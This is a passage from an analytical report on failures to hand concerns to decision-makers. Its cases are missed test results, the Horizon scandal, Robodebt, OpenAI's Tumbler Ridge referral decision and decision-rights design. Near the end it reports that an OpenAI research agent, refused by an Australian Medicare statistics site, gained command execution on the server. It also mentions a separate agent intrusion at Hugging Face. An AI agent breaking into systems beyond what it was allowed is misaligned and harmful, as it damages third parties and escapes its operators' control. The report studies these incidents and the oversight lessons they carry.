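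Test results often arrive after the patient has left hospital. *Discharging Patients With Pending Microbiology Cultures* (2025) summarises a study by Roy and colleagues in which 41 per cent of patients left with at least one result pending, and about 9 per cent of the late results called for some action. The discharging doctors were unaware of these results more than 60 per cent of the time, and more than 12 per cent required urgent follow-up. The review also cites El-Kareh and colleagues, who examined 77,349 microbiology results and found that 11 per cent of positive cultures became final only after discharge. Of those, 4.2 per cent were clinically important and still unaddressed when the patient left. Timing explains some of the missed results. At one Sydney hospital, tests ordered on the day of discharge accounted for 47 per cent of them, according to *Critical Test Result Recall Supporting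 System (CTR RSS) Improves Follow-Up among Patients* (2022).

Nobody has a reliable overall rate for failures to follow up test results. *Factors influencing digital review of pathology test results in an inpatient setting* gives a range of 1 to 22.9 per cent of inpatient admissions, with more failures where care passes from one setting to another. The paediatric study cites a review that found failures for 20 to 61 per cent of results for discharged patients. Some researchers count admissions and others count results, and they define follow-up differently. Asking doctors doesn't produce a reliable rate either. In *Emergency Physicians’ Views of Direct Notification of Laboratory and Radiology Results*, about one in five of the physicians surveyed said they had missed results in the past year, and half did not know whether they had.

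### Seeing a message and taking it on

Singh, Thomas and colleagues tested the simplest explanation, that doctors don't see the results, in *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (2009). They studied a US Veterans Affairs hospital whose software alerted clinicians to seriously abnormal scans. Over about eight months, 123,638 imaging studies produced 1,196 alerts. Tracking software recorded whether a clinician opened each alert within two weeks. The researchers then checked medical records and contacted the clinicians to find out whether anyone had acted within four weeks, for example by ordering another test.

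Clinicians left 18 per cent of the alerts unopened, but opening an alert made little difference to whether it received timely follow-up. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3 per cent of the opened alerts and 9.7 per cent of the unopened ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Clinicians had opened about 71 of the 92 alerts that lacked timely follow-up, so a hospital that checked only unopened alerts would have missed about three-quarters of the failures. Most of its checks would also have been unnecessary, because clinicians followed up about nine in ten of the unopened alerts anyway, presumably after finding the result some other way.

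Acknowledging a message only confirms that someone has seen it, whereas taking responsibility for it means committing to make sure the next step happens or finding someone else who agrees to do so. A doctor who opens an alert on a busy morning has acknowledged it, but may reasonably assume that the specialist or the family doctor will follow up. *Delayed or failure to follow-up abnormal breast cancer screening mammograms* (2021) reviews a study in which Smith and colleagues interviewed primary care doctors, who complained of overloaded inboxes and of not knowing whose job the follow-up was. *Understanding missed opportunities for more timely diagnosis of cancer in symptomatic patients* also lists uncertainty about who is "in charge" of the patient among the possible reasons for missed results.

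Hospital software mostly records whether staff acknowledged a result. Before an Australian emergency department began recording acknowledgements electronically, staff had documented them for 70.6 per cent of 1,654 radiology reports, according to *Does health information technology improve acknowledgement of radiology results*. At the paediatric study's hospital, inpatient staff took an average of 8.4 days to mark a result as "done", with departments ranging from 0.4 to 44 days. Neither figure measures how many patients got treatment. A doctor can press "done" after arranging a prescription or just to clear the screen.

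Sending more messages helps only up to a point. In a 2014 trial by Dalal and colleagues, automated emails about test results that arrived after discharge raised the share of discharging doctors who knew of them from 38 to 76 per cent. In *Impact of Automated Notification on Follow-up of Actionable Tests Pending at Discharge* (2018), Dalal, Schaffer and colleagues found that the emails led to earlier action but did not significantly increase the share of results with documented follow-up, except among patients whose own doctors belonged to the hospital's network. About 40 per cent of the results that needed action had no follow-up on record.

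Sometimes the message never arrives. *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records* (2009) describes a hospital where staff had set up the alert software incorrectly, so over a third of positive bowel cancer screening tests never reached the patient's primary care doctor. After engineers corrected the settings, the share of positive tests without timely follow-up fell from 29.9 to 5.4 per cent. An organisation should rule out this kind of fault before it redesigns anyone's job.

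### What Horizon's support staff knew

Horizon is the accounting system, supplied by Fujitsu, that British post office branches have used since about 1999. The Post Office held postmasters, who run branches under contract, liable for shortfalls that Horizon showed. Between 2000 and 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales on the basis of Horizon data. The public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that bugs could make Horizon show losses that did not exist. It also found that a number of Post Office employees, senior and junior, knew this or should have known it. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people.

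The records of Lee Castleton's branch at Marine Drive show how a report could circulate for weeks before anyone with the full data looked at it. Postmasters could call two helpdesks, one run by the Post Office and one by Fujitsu. The Post Office helpdesk was supposed to rule out user error before Fujitsu investigated the software. Fujitsu's helpdesk could then refer the problem to the System Support Centre, the only team that could see every transaction at a branch.

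Anne Chambers, who worked in that centre, traces the calls in *Second Witness Statement of Anne Chambers* (2023). The branch reported a discrepancy to the Post Office on 14 January 2004 and another a week later. On 28 January, the Post Office's helpdesk suggested trying Fujitsu, whose staff said the Post Office had to investigate thoroughly first. The branch asked Fujitsu again the next day, and Fujitsu again sent it back to the Post Office. The case reached Chambers on 26 February, six weeks after the first call. She never had access to the Post Office helpdesk's log while she worked at Fujitsu.

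Chambers found no sign of a system error, but she couldn't explain the losses. She concluded that either the recorded transactions did not match the branch's real business or somebody was declaring the cash inaccurately. Investigating further required a visit to the branch, which Fujitsu's staff were not allowed to make. She told a colleague who could raise the matter with the Post Office, then closed the ticket under the category "Advice and guidance given", although the losses were still unexplained.

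The Post Office later sued Castleton over the losses and won. In *Afterthoughts on the Castleton case* (2023), a memo from January 2007 that the inquiry has published, Chambers wrote that she had spent only a few hours on the original call and had looked at a couple of weeks' data. Nobody had reviewed the technical evidence between that call and the trial, where she had to answer questions about the whole system as if she were an expert witness. Her narrow answer to a support call had become evidence that Horizon worked. She also wrote that Fujitsu had failed to disclose some relevant logs. Fujitsu's helpdesk incurred a penalty for passing certain calls up to her team, which she thought led its staff to close too many of them without proper investigation.

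Whether a bug caused Castleton's losses is a separate question. Chambers wrote in 2007 that she was sure her analysis was correct. Castleton's lawyers attacked her trial evidence in their submissions to the inquiry, and her lawyers rejected the attack as unfair in a *Note for the Inquiry on behalf of Anne Chambers* (2024). Even if she was right about the branch, the case went to trial without the second look she thought sensible.

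Evidence about other branches did not help Castleton. An expert, Coyne, had studied the support calls from a branch in Cleveleys and judged that 63 of them were "without doubt" about system failures. Talbot, a Post Office lawyer, told the inquiry she had thought Cleveleys an "isolated case" and its evidence not relevant to Castleton's, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesia hides names of individuals behind Post Offices head on a spike*. Morgan, the barrister in the case, recalls in his witness statement, *Richard Morgan KC*, being told that nobody had identified a problem with Horizon at Castleton's branch. He did not remember receiving anything about Fujitsu's or the Post Office's investigations beyond what was in his brief. Some support staff could not see a wider pattern either. In a transcript from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), a Fujitsu worker who had worked there only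 a few months agreed that there was pressure to get a fix and keep going, and could not comment on longer-term plans to correct bugs.

Horizon Online replaced the original Horizon system in 2010, and that September a bug was discovered that caused mismatches between receipts and payments. It affected up to 62 branches, and Fujitsu prepared a paper on it for a meeting with the Post Office the same month. According to closing submissions to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) by counsel for Paula Vennells, the former chief executive, the head of IT heard about the bug in February 2011 and another senior IT manager knew by early March, but Vennells did not learn of it until May 2013. Prosecutions that relied on Horizon data continued in England and Wales until that autumn.

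The Post Office's counsel accepted on the same day that staff had not shared key information about Horizon and the prosecutions based on it with other parts of the organisation or with people above them. When the Post Office separated from Royal Mail in 2012, nobody made sure that incoming board members and executives knew that the Post Office brought its own prosecutions, or how much these depended on Horizon data. An executive who didn't know this could hear about an accounting bug and see no reason to ask whether it affected any convictions.

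People still dispute how much of the Horizon scandal was a failure to pass on information. Vennells had an interest in presenting it that way, while Fujitsu, which apologised in its submissions for supporting the prosecutions (Fujitsu, 2024), had an interest in showing that the information had been passed on. Its counsel told the inquiry that at least 70 people at the Post Office and Royal Mail, including in-house lawyers and investigators, had known of errors in Horizon (Newsio, *At least 70 people in Post Office and Royal Mail knew*, 2024). If that is right, the knowledge had reached people close to the prosecutions, and better channels would not have been enough.

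The inquiry's finding that employees "knew or, at the very least, should have known" is consistent with both accounts. Its chair, Sir Wyn Williams, has kept the supporting evidence for later volumes, and the law bars him from deciding anyone's criminal or civil liability. On 8 July 2026, he wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that those volumes were still some months from completion. By May, police had interviewed 13 of their 53 people of interest, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

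### Keeping a concern attached to its cases

One remedy is to give each concern a single identifier and attach it to every case the fault may have affected. At the benefits agency, an engineer could write a search that finds all claims with two four-weekly payments in one month, including those nobody has reviewed. The appeals officer would then see a warning when she opened the man's file. Anyone who reported the fault again would add claims to the same record, and reopen it if it was closed. The agency would close the record only after dealing with every linked claim. It would count a new software version as a fix only after engineers had rerun the claims the old version got wrong and got the right answers. Williams is similarly cautious about the current version of Horizon, in use since 2017. He first assumed that it was much more robust than its predecessors, but now says that this assumption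 may not be wholly justified.

The evidence for linking cases in this way is indirect. *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* reports on focus groups with 44 staff at two Veterans Affairs sites. Participants asked for better tracking of critical alerts, but the researchers did not test whether tracking works. *Medical Home Implementation and Follow-Up of Cancer-Related Abnormal Test Results* (2024) describes software that searches patients' records for abnormal results with no timely follow-up. It can find a result even if a doctor has opened the alert and forgotten it. The researchers used the software to measure missed follow-up on six kinds of test over 14 years, which shows that such searches are feasible on a large scale but does not show that they help patients.

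The Post Office says it now publishes known Horizon defects to branches within 48 hours of identifying them, and that postmasters can dispute a shortfall by pressing a button. That is an improvement, but postmasters still have to work out that a defect explains the shortfall. An identifier also can't connect a case to a fault that nobody has recognised yet. For those cases, Chambers made a better suggestion in 2007, which was to review all the technical evidence once someone blames the system and there is any sign that the case may go to court.

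A concern also needs a named owner until it is closed. The owner has to know where the concern is and chase it, but doesn't have to repair the fault. The imaging study gives some support for naming only one person, because alerts sent to more than one clinician had about twice the odds of going without timely follow-up. Clinicians with more complicated patients may have received more of these alerts, which would explain part of the difference. The organisation has to name a replacement before an owner goes on leave or changes jobs.

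The next person responsible for a concern should have to accept it explicitly, and the sender should keep it until then. Under this rule, the Post Office's helpdesk would have had to keep Castleton's case until somebody at Fujitsu accepted it, rather than dropping it by suggesting another number. In the imaging study, the odds of missing follow-up were 88 per cent lower when the radiologist also spoke to the clinician. The true effect is probably smaller, because radiologists may have phoned about the most alarming scans, which clinicians would have pursued anyway. But a clinician on the phone can say "she isn't my patient any more", and the radiologist then knows to call someone else. Recipients should also have to write what they will do next, as in the handoff record, or they would soon click "accept" just to clear the screen.

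Finally, an organisation can block a stopped process from restarting until someone has reviewed the open concerns about it. Similarly, airline engineers must repair or formally defer a recorded defect before an aircraft's next flight. For automated systems, the evidence for such a block comes from incidents, not experiments. When OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July 2026, a block might have brought the message board to its leaders' attention, but only if somebody had recorded the earlier sightings as concerns and left them open. If the on-call staff had closed the June alert as ordinary test traffic, a search for open concerns would have missed it. The review should therefore include recently closed concerns about the same system.

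If staff must resolve every concern before restarting a system, trivial faults will keep useful systems switched off, and people will close concerns in bulk just before a restart. Requiring only a review is more practical. The person in charge may still restart the system with a known fault, but must record that they know about it.

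## When a concern reaches the decision-maker and nothing changes

Suppose the benefits agency in the invented case has done everything right so far. The reviewer's record on four-weekly pay is complete, it arrives before the payment file goes to the bank, and an engineer has linked it to every affected claim. The head of housing support opens it on Wednesday. A month later, the software is still rejecting the same claims, and the space for the decision reads "Noted. No change at present."

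That entry could mean several things. The head of housing support may not know whether she is allowed to hold the rejections, and she and the director may each be waiting for the other to act. She may know that she can only recommend a hold, and have sent a recommendation that nobody has read. Or she may have found that the agency's rule for suspending software covers "outages", and concluded that rejecting the wrong people doesn't count as one.

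The decision-maker may also have understood the claim, the evidence and the urgency, and decided to carry on because a manual queue would do more harm. This is an *informed refusal*, not a handoff failure. In the other three situations, the handoff has failed even though the record arrived, because nobody with the power to act on the concern has considered it on its merits.

A list of each official's powers would help one who doesn't know what she may decide, but it wouldn't resolve an informed refusal, which needs an appeal, a regulator or a different official. An investigator therefore has to know which of the four cases occurred, and can't tell from a reply of "Noted", which is consistent with all of them.

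### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's abuse-detection systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided the case did not meet its threshold for referral, and banned the account. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an educational assistant at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI says it learned only after the attack that she had opened a second account following the ban.

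The concern here was about a user, although the plaintiffs in the later lawsuits also criticise how ChatGPT answered her. The concern went from an automated flag to human reviewers to somebody who could act, as a concern about faulty software would.

OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and the company says it found no credible or imminent planning. The attack came eight months later, so OpenAI may have been right that it was not imminent. The lawsuits claim that reviewers found the threat credible, but a threat can be credible without being imminent. If the lawsuits describe the reviewers' view accurately, their concern was closer to a belief that someone who knew more about Van Rootselaar should look into her, which the threshold was not written to assess. The police did know more, since they had dealt with her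 before over her mental health.

OpenAI banned her for breaking its usage policy, and closing her account was the right penalty for that. But the ban also made the case look dealt with, and it did nothing about any danger she posed to other people.

Later that February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its referral criteria more flexible and would now refer an account like this one. If the same messages would now qualify, that suggests the threshold mattered more than any gap in the evidence. The published wording has changed less. In April, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026), the company wrote that it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Those words still seem to exclude a credible threat with no specified date, so whether such a threat is referred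 depends largely on how staff interpret them.

In December, 21 American prosecutors complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate a plan to harm others. WSOC-TV's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* reports that the prosecutors want people to review high-risk conversations about firearms and refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams. Reviewers could send crisis teams the cases that worry them but aren't emergencies.

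### Who decided against telling the police

Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and thirty people who were at the school filed further complaints on 2 September. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations to pose "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which was led by Chris Lehane and handled public relations and policy, overruled the investigators, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia's lawsuit instead blames Altman and other leaders, and cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a blog post that relays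 the Guardian's reporting. No court has ruled on these allegations.

OpenAI denies these claims. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that investigators report to him, and said political or public relations factors had played no part. In the remarks NPR quotes, Kwon does not say who made the decision or whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

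The case could therefore belong to more than one of the categories above. If a senior person read the investigators' reasoning and disagreed, OpenAI made an informed refusal. If somebody only compared a short summary with the threshold, the concern failed because the rule's criteria concerned something else. Altman's published letter in April, which regretted that nobody had told the police, is consistent with both explanations.

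Privacy is OpenAI's best argument for a high threshold for reporting users, whether or not it was the reason in June 2025. People tell chatbots about violent fantasies, novels in progress and thoughts they would never act on. A company that reported all of this would send armed police to the homes of harmless and sometimes very distressed people, and others would stop confiding in its chatbot. The objection about hindsight applies here too, as it did to the warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. An outsider who doesn't know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed that summer can't say how many harmless users it would have reported under a lower threshold.

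In court, OpenAI has invoked privacy more narrowly, to keep the conversations out of the public record. It cited an American law on stored communications, privacy considerations in British Columbia and the continuing police investigation. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December 2026. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. She ordered the plaintiffs' complaints made public by 8 December, with only a name and weapon-making instructions removed. The conversations will help outsiders judge how alarming the messages were, but they can't show what the reviewers recommended or who rejected their recommendations.

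OpenAI has also asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), it argues that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had compared OpenAI to a psychotherapist, who in California must sometimes protect people threatened by a patient. OpenAI replies that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The lack of any mention of the school could matter even if the court accepted the comparison, because California's rule for therapists requires a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

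OpenAI would prefer a trial in British Columbia, and the judge set a hearing on the location for 17 December. Documents about the company's policies might reveal more about the decision than the conversations do. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce some of these documents, mainly for an inquiry into how ChatGPT uses personal information. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the company is contesting the order.

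### Robodebt's legal warnings

Records are much fuller for Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used software to claim back welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, questioned ministers and officials under oath and published its report in July 2023. The Department of Human Services made the payments and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it.

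Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied the departments with income totals for longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme estimated fortnightly income by averaging these totals. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The software would spread her annual total of A$26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she claimed. Unless she could produce payslips that might be years old, she would receive a bill.

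Late in 2014, before the scheme began, Social Services' own lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, a briefing to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, indicated that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later stated that no change was needed and did not mention averaging.

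The Royal Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed. He rejects this finding. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading and kept quiet, knowing that the minister wanted the scheme and that it could not deliver the promised savings without averaging. She had told the inquiry that it was an oversight.

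Ministers could not weigh the legal risk because nobody had mentioned it to them, so for Cabinet this was a handoff failure. But anyone who knew of the advice and let the proposal go ahead came closer to refusing the concern. A refusal at one level can keep a concern from reaching the next. An investigator who looked only at Cabinet's papers would miss the refusal, find a communication problem, and perhaps recommend a better form.

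More warnings came in 2017, after the scheme had expanded and thousands of people had complained. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average did not prove a debt. He could set aside the debts in those cases but could not stop the software from issuing more. Human Services neither applied his rulings to other people's debts nor appealed them. An appeal would have brought the question before a higher level of the tribunal that publishes its reasons.

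The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also examined the scheme that year. In his report, he recommended clearer letters and better support. He accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department held, but he did not resolve whether the department could lawfully demand the money. Officials then cited the report in the scheme's defence. The Royal Commission later found that the departments had misled the Ombudsman's office. Officials also had a departmental lawyer's opinion from January 2017 that averaging was acceptable as a last resort, although the software used it routinely when people didn't supply other information.

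In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt. The department never asked for a final version, and the scheme continued for another 15 months. It stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal adviser, had reached the same conclusion as Clayton Utz and while a case was pending in the Federal Court. That court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people.

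The draft opinion is the hardest of these warnings to classify. Lawyers in the department had read it, so someone understood it, but a draft doesn't require anyone to make a decision. Leaving it unfinished had the same effect as refusing to act on it, but nobody had to sign a refusal.

### Who pays for stopping

In both cases, the people who could act stood to lose by acting, and others were harmed when they did not. In the earlier example of when to pause, the expected harm of £50,000 outweighed the £19,000 risk of stopping unnecessarily. But if the company would bear only a fifth of that harm, or £10,000, it does better by carrying on. Pausing would be in its own interests only if it bore more than 38 per cent of the harm.

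Timing also discourages the individual official from acting. If she stops the benefits software, complaints about late payments arrive the same week and she is blamed for them. If she was right to stop it, the wrongful rejections never happen, so she can't point to them to justify the delays. If she lets it run, the harm arrives later, is spread over hundreds of claimants, and has many possible causes. Even an official who cares about the claimants may therefore find the reasons for waiting a little more persuasive than she otherwise would.

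Robodebt fits this pattern closely. The government had budgeted for more than A$1 billion in savings from the scheme. Admitting that averaging was unlawful would have meant giving up those savings, repaying what the scheme had already collected and explaining why nobody had spoken up earlier. With every month of delay, the amount to repay grew and the silence became harder to explain. People on low incomes bore the harm, and the inquiry heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the department pursued them for debts.

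The incentives in the Tumbler Ridge case are less clear. A referral takes staff time and may lose OpenAI some of its users' trust, while a missed threat can lead to strangers' deaths. But a mistaken referral also harms someone outside the company, the user whom the police visit. OpenAI's commercial interest in confidentiality and its users' interest in privacy both weigh against referral, so the decision not to refer doesn't by itself show which of them the company had in mind. If the lawsuits succeed, OpenAI would have to pay for some of the harm from a missed threat, whatever its motives were.

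### Decision rights

*Decision rights* are a written statement of who may pause, stop or restart what. In its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI promised a protocol with clearer decision rights for incidents of misalignment. The planned protocol will cover pausing or ending the affected activity, isolating systems, imposing other containment measures, coordinating notices to affected parties, and approving the return to normal operation. OpenAI will also specify which teams must take part in a response.

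Listing restoration separately is sensible because stopping and restarting are different decisions, and the restart on 7 July went ahead without knowledge of the message board. Notifying outsiders also deserves its own entry, because the person who can end an experiment may not have the authority to call another company.

The published plan lists the decisions but not who will make them. That gap matters because it is still unclear who decided on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. The report also describes a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff, which assesses risks and makes recommendations to the company's leadership but, like Ofqual's advisory group, needs someone else to act.

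For the benefits agency, a usable statement of decision rights could fit on half a page:

| Decision | Who may take it | If that person is away | Who must hear at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold one claim | Any reviewer | Any other reviewer | Team leader |
| Hold all rejections of people on four-weekly pay | Head of housing support | Duty manager | Supplier and appeals officers |
| Switch off the income check | Official in charge of the software | Head of housing support | Supplier and payments staff |
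| Switch it back on | Official in charge of the software, with the head of housing support's agreement | The check stays off | The reviewer who raised the concern |

Each row of the table names one person or role, because two people with equal authority can each wait for the other to act. The column for absences is just as important, since a fault may appear while the official is on holiday. More junior people handle smaller measures, which they can take quickly and with less damage if they are wrong. The pause rule covers what happens while everyone waits for a decision.

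The table doesn't specify when the head of housing support should hold the rejections, and a threshold for that can fail even when she knows the decision is hers. An organisation can test its thresholds by asking what happens to a concern that falls just below each one. At OpenAI in June 2025, such a concern seems to have led to a ban. It might have been better to set a lower threshold for a second opinion from a specialist in violence, or for a fresh review a month later, and keep the high threshold for calling the police. Those steps would have intruded less on the user's privacy than a referral to the police, but they would have taken reviewers' time, and a later review would have found nothing new unless somebody had connected the second account to the first.

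### Reasons and replies

The decision-maker should record what they read, what they chose and why, and send the answer to the person who raised the concern. An answer such as "No hold, because the manual queue would delay 3,000 other claims by two weeks; I will look again on the 14th" takes a minute to write. Like the restatement in the handoff record, it lets the reviewer check that the official has understood the concern, and it gives her a reason she can dispute.

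Such replies also let readers tell the four situations apart. An official who lacks the authority has to say so in writing, and the reviewer can then go to someone else. If the official has applied a threshold, they have to name it, so any reader can check whether it fits the concern.

When an employee escalates an AI safety concern, OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has the compliance team find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. This check is almost exactly what is needed to tell a handoff failure from an informed refusal. The team can pass the concern on to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee.

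The policy promises less to the person who raised the concern. An employee who reports misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, should get an acknowledgement within two business days, normally an update within 30 days, and as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow. For a concern about AI safety, the policy sets no deadlines and promises only that compliance will follow up and say when the review is over. The policy notes that people can disagree about such matters in good faith and that not everyone will be satisfied. That is fair, but an employee can accept a disagreement more easily after hearing the reasons for it. AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers at AI companies, welcomed the separate route for safety concerns but found it unclear whether the experts who advise on them come from inside the company.

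In September 2026, OpenAI added a process for reporting misbehavior by its models. Any employee can flag a case and ask the company to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Senior safety and alignment leaders then decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. The process would not have covered Van Rootselaar's account, because the concern there was about what a person might do.

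A duty to give written reasons has drawbacks. A lawyer may advise against giving them because a plaintiff can later quote them in court, and an official who fears this will write as little as possible. Some replies must also omit information, such as another person's medical history. A decision-maker determined to carry on can write a plausible reason for doing so. The duty works best on decision-makers who haven't thought about the concern, who are probably more common than dishonest ones.

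### Whether these rules would have changed either case

Whether decision rights would have helped in the Tumbler Ridge case depends on who made the decision, which is disputed. The plaintiffs allege that executives outside the process overruled the investigators. If so, a rule that gave the decision to a named safety official might have led to a call to the RCMP. OpenAI's account implies that the proper people applied the threshold, in which case the same rule would have confirmed their authority without changing the outcome. Under that account, the looser criteria that OpenAI later described to the Canadian government would have led to a call, if the company is right about how it would apply them.

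A duty to give reasons might have helped under either account. Someone would have had to write that the threat was not imminent and that a ban was enough. The reviewers could have replied that a banned user can open another account, which is what she did. They might still have been overruled, but OpenAI would now have a record of who decided and why. Even a referral might not have saved anyone, since nobody knows what the RCMP would have done with a report of worrying messages eight months before the attack.

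Clearer decision rights would have done little about Robodebt, because everyone already knew that ministers could stop the scheme and a tribunal member could not. Giving the departments' lawyers the right to block programmes they considered unlawful would have changed who could stop it, but it would also have let a cautious lawyer hold up lawful programmes.

The Royal Commission more modestly recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. This would probably have mattered in 2015, because the original advice would have reached ministers without first being summarised by people who had a reason to leave it out. Ministers could then have changed the law, dropped averaging or knowingly taken the risk, and the inquiry could easily have established which they chose.

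By 2018, a duty to record reasons might have been more useful. An official who had to explain in writing why the department was still sending out bills, when it already had Clayton Utz's draft advice, would have struggled to write a justification she was willing to sign. She could have asked for a final opinion or told the minister, and either step would have been difficult to ignore. But she could also have written that the advice was only a draft and that the department was considering it. The bills could then have continued unless someone outside the department was entitled to see that answer and ask when the department would finish considering the advice.

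## Handoffs from one organisation to another

In the invented case, the team leader forwarded the reviewer's email to the software supplier, where a technician closed the ticket. The two worked for different organisations, which made this mistake easier to make and harder to notice. The team leader couldn't see in the supplier's system that the ticket was closed, and the technician couldn't look up the reviewer's sample. They may also have judged urgency differently. An agency's first concern is claimants who will miss their rent, while a supplier may rank tickets by how much of its software has stopped working. The income check was still running, so the supplier may have given the ticket a low rank.

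People write more cautiously to another organisation than to their own colleagues. A technician who confirms to an agency that his company's software wrongly rejected several hundred people a week has given that agency evidence for a legal claim. The sender also may not know whom to tell. Within one organisation, a director above both teams can usually resolve these problems, but often only a regulator or a court has authority over two separate organisations.

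The agency and its supplier at least have a contract and a help desk, but an organisation whose website an AI agent breaks into may never have dealt with the agent's developer.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze publice*. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run commands on the server. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal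 use and lacked some of the safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

Services Australia did not notice the breach of a site it runs, so the agency depended on OpenAI to tell it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's Jason Kwon agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it.

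On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the case. Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, used them to compile a timeline:

| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI records the breach | 18 June to 12 August | 55 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Security staff at the agency see the email | 2.42 am on 10 September to 2.12 pm on 11 September | 35½ hours |
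| They begin to validate the report | 11 to 14 September | 3 days, including a weekend |
| They confirm the flaw, tell the national cyber agency and take the site offline | 14 to 15 September | 2 working days |
| The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear about it | 15 to 19 September | 4 days |

The timeline puts the breach between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) uses the Californian date. The 84 days in the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* are counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. The count is 83 days when both dates are in the same time zone.

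The date of 12 August is less certain, because the timeline shows only that OpenAI had documented the breach by then. OpenAI may have known earlier, so the 55 days are a maximum and the 29 days a minimum.

Most of the 55 days were a detection failure. OpenAI found the breach during a review of past agent activity that it began after the Hugging Face intrusion came to light in late July. For the first month, nobody was looking for cases like this one, so a better reporting line would not have helped. The next 29 days were a handoff failure, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach but nobody at Services Australia did. OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

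Services Australia also lost time. Its staff check the mailbox once a day, so they should have seen the email within 24 hours. It waited 35½ hours, so they either missed it on the first day or did not check. The agency's cybersecurity operations centre works around the clock, but the email still waited for the daily check and then for most of a weekend. Once staff began validating the report, they needed only two working days to confirm the flaw and take the site offline.

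The shutdown came a little over five and a half days after the email arrived, or about 6 per cent of the time between the breach and the shutdown. Watching the mailbox more closely would have saved a few days with little effort. But by then the site had been open to the same attack for nearly three months, most of that time before the agency heard anything.

### How the agency understood the report

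In its email, OpenAI described a "security vulnerability". It said a model had made the server carry out instructions, had read parts of the server's program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. A briefing to the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, repeated this reassurance on 18 September.

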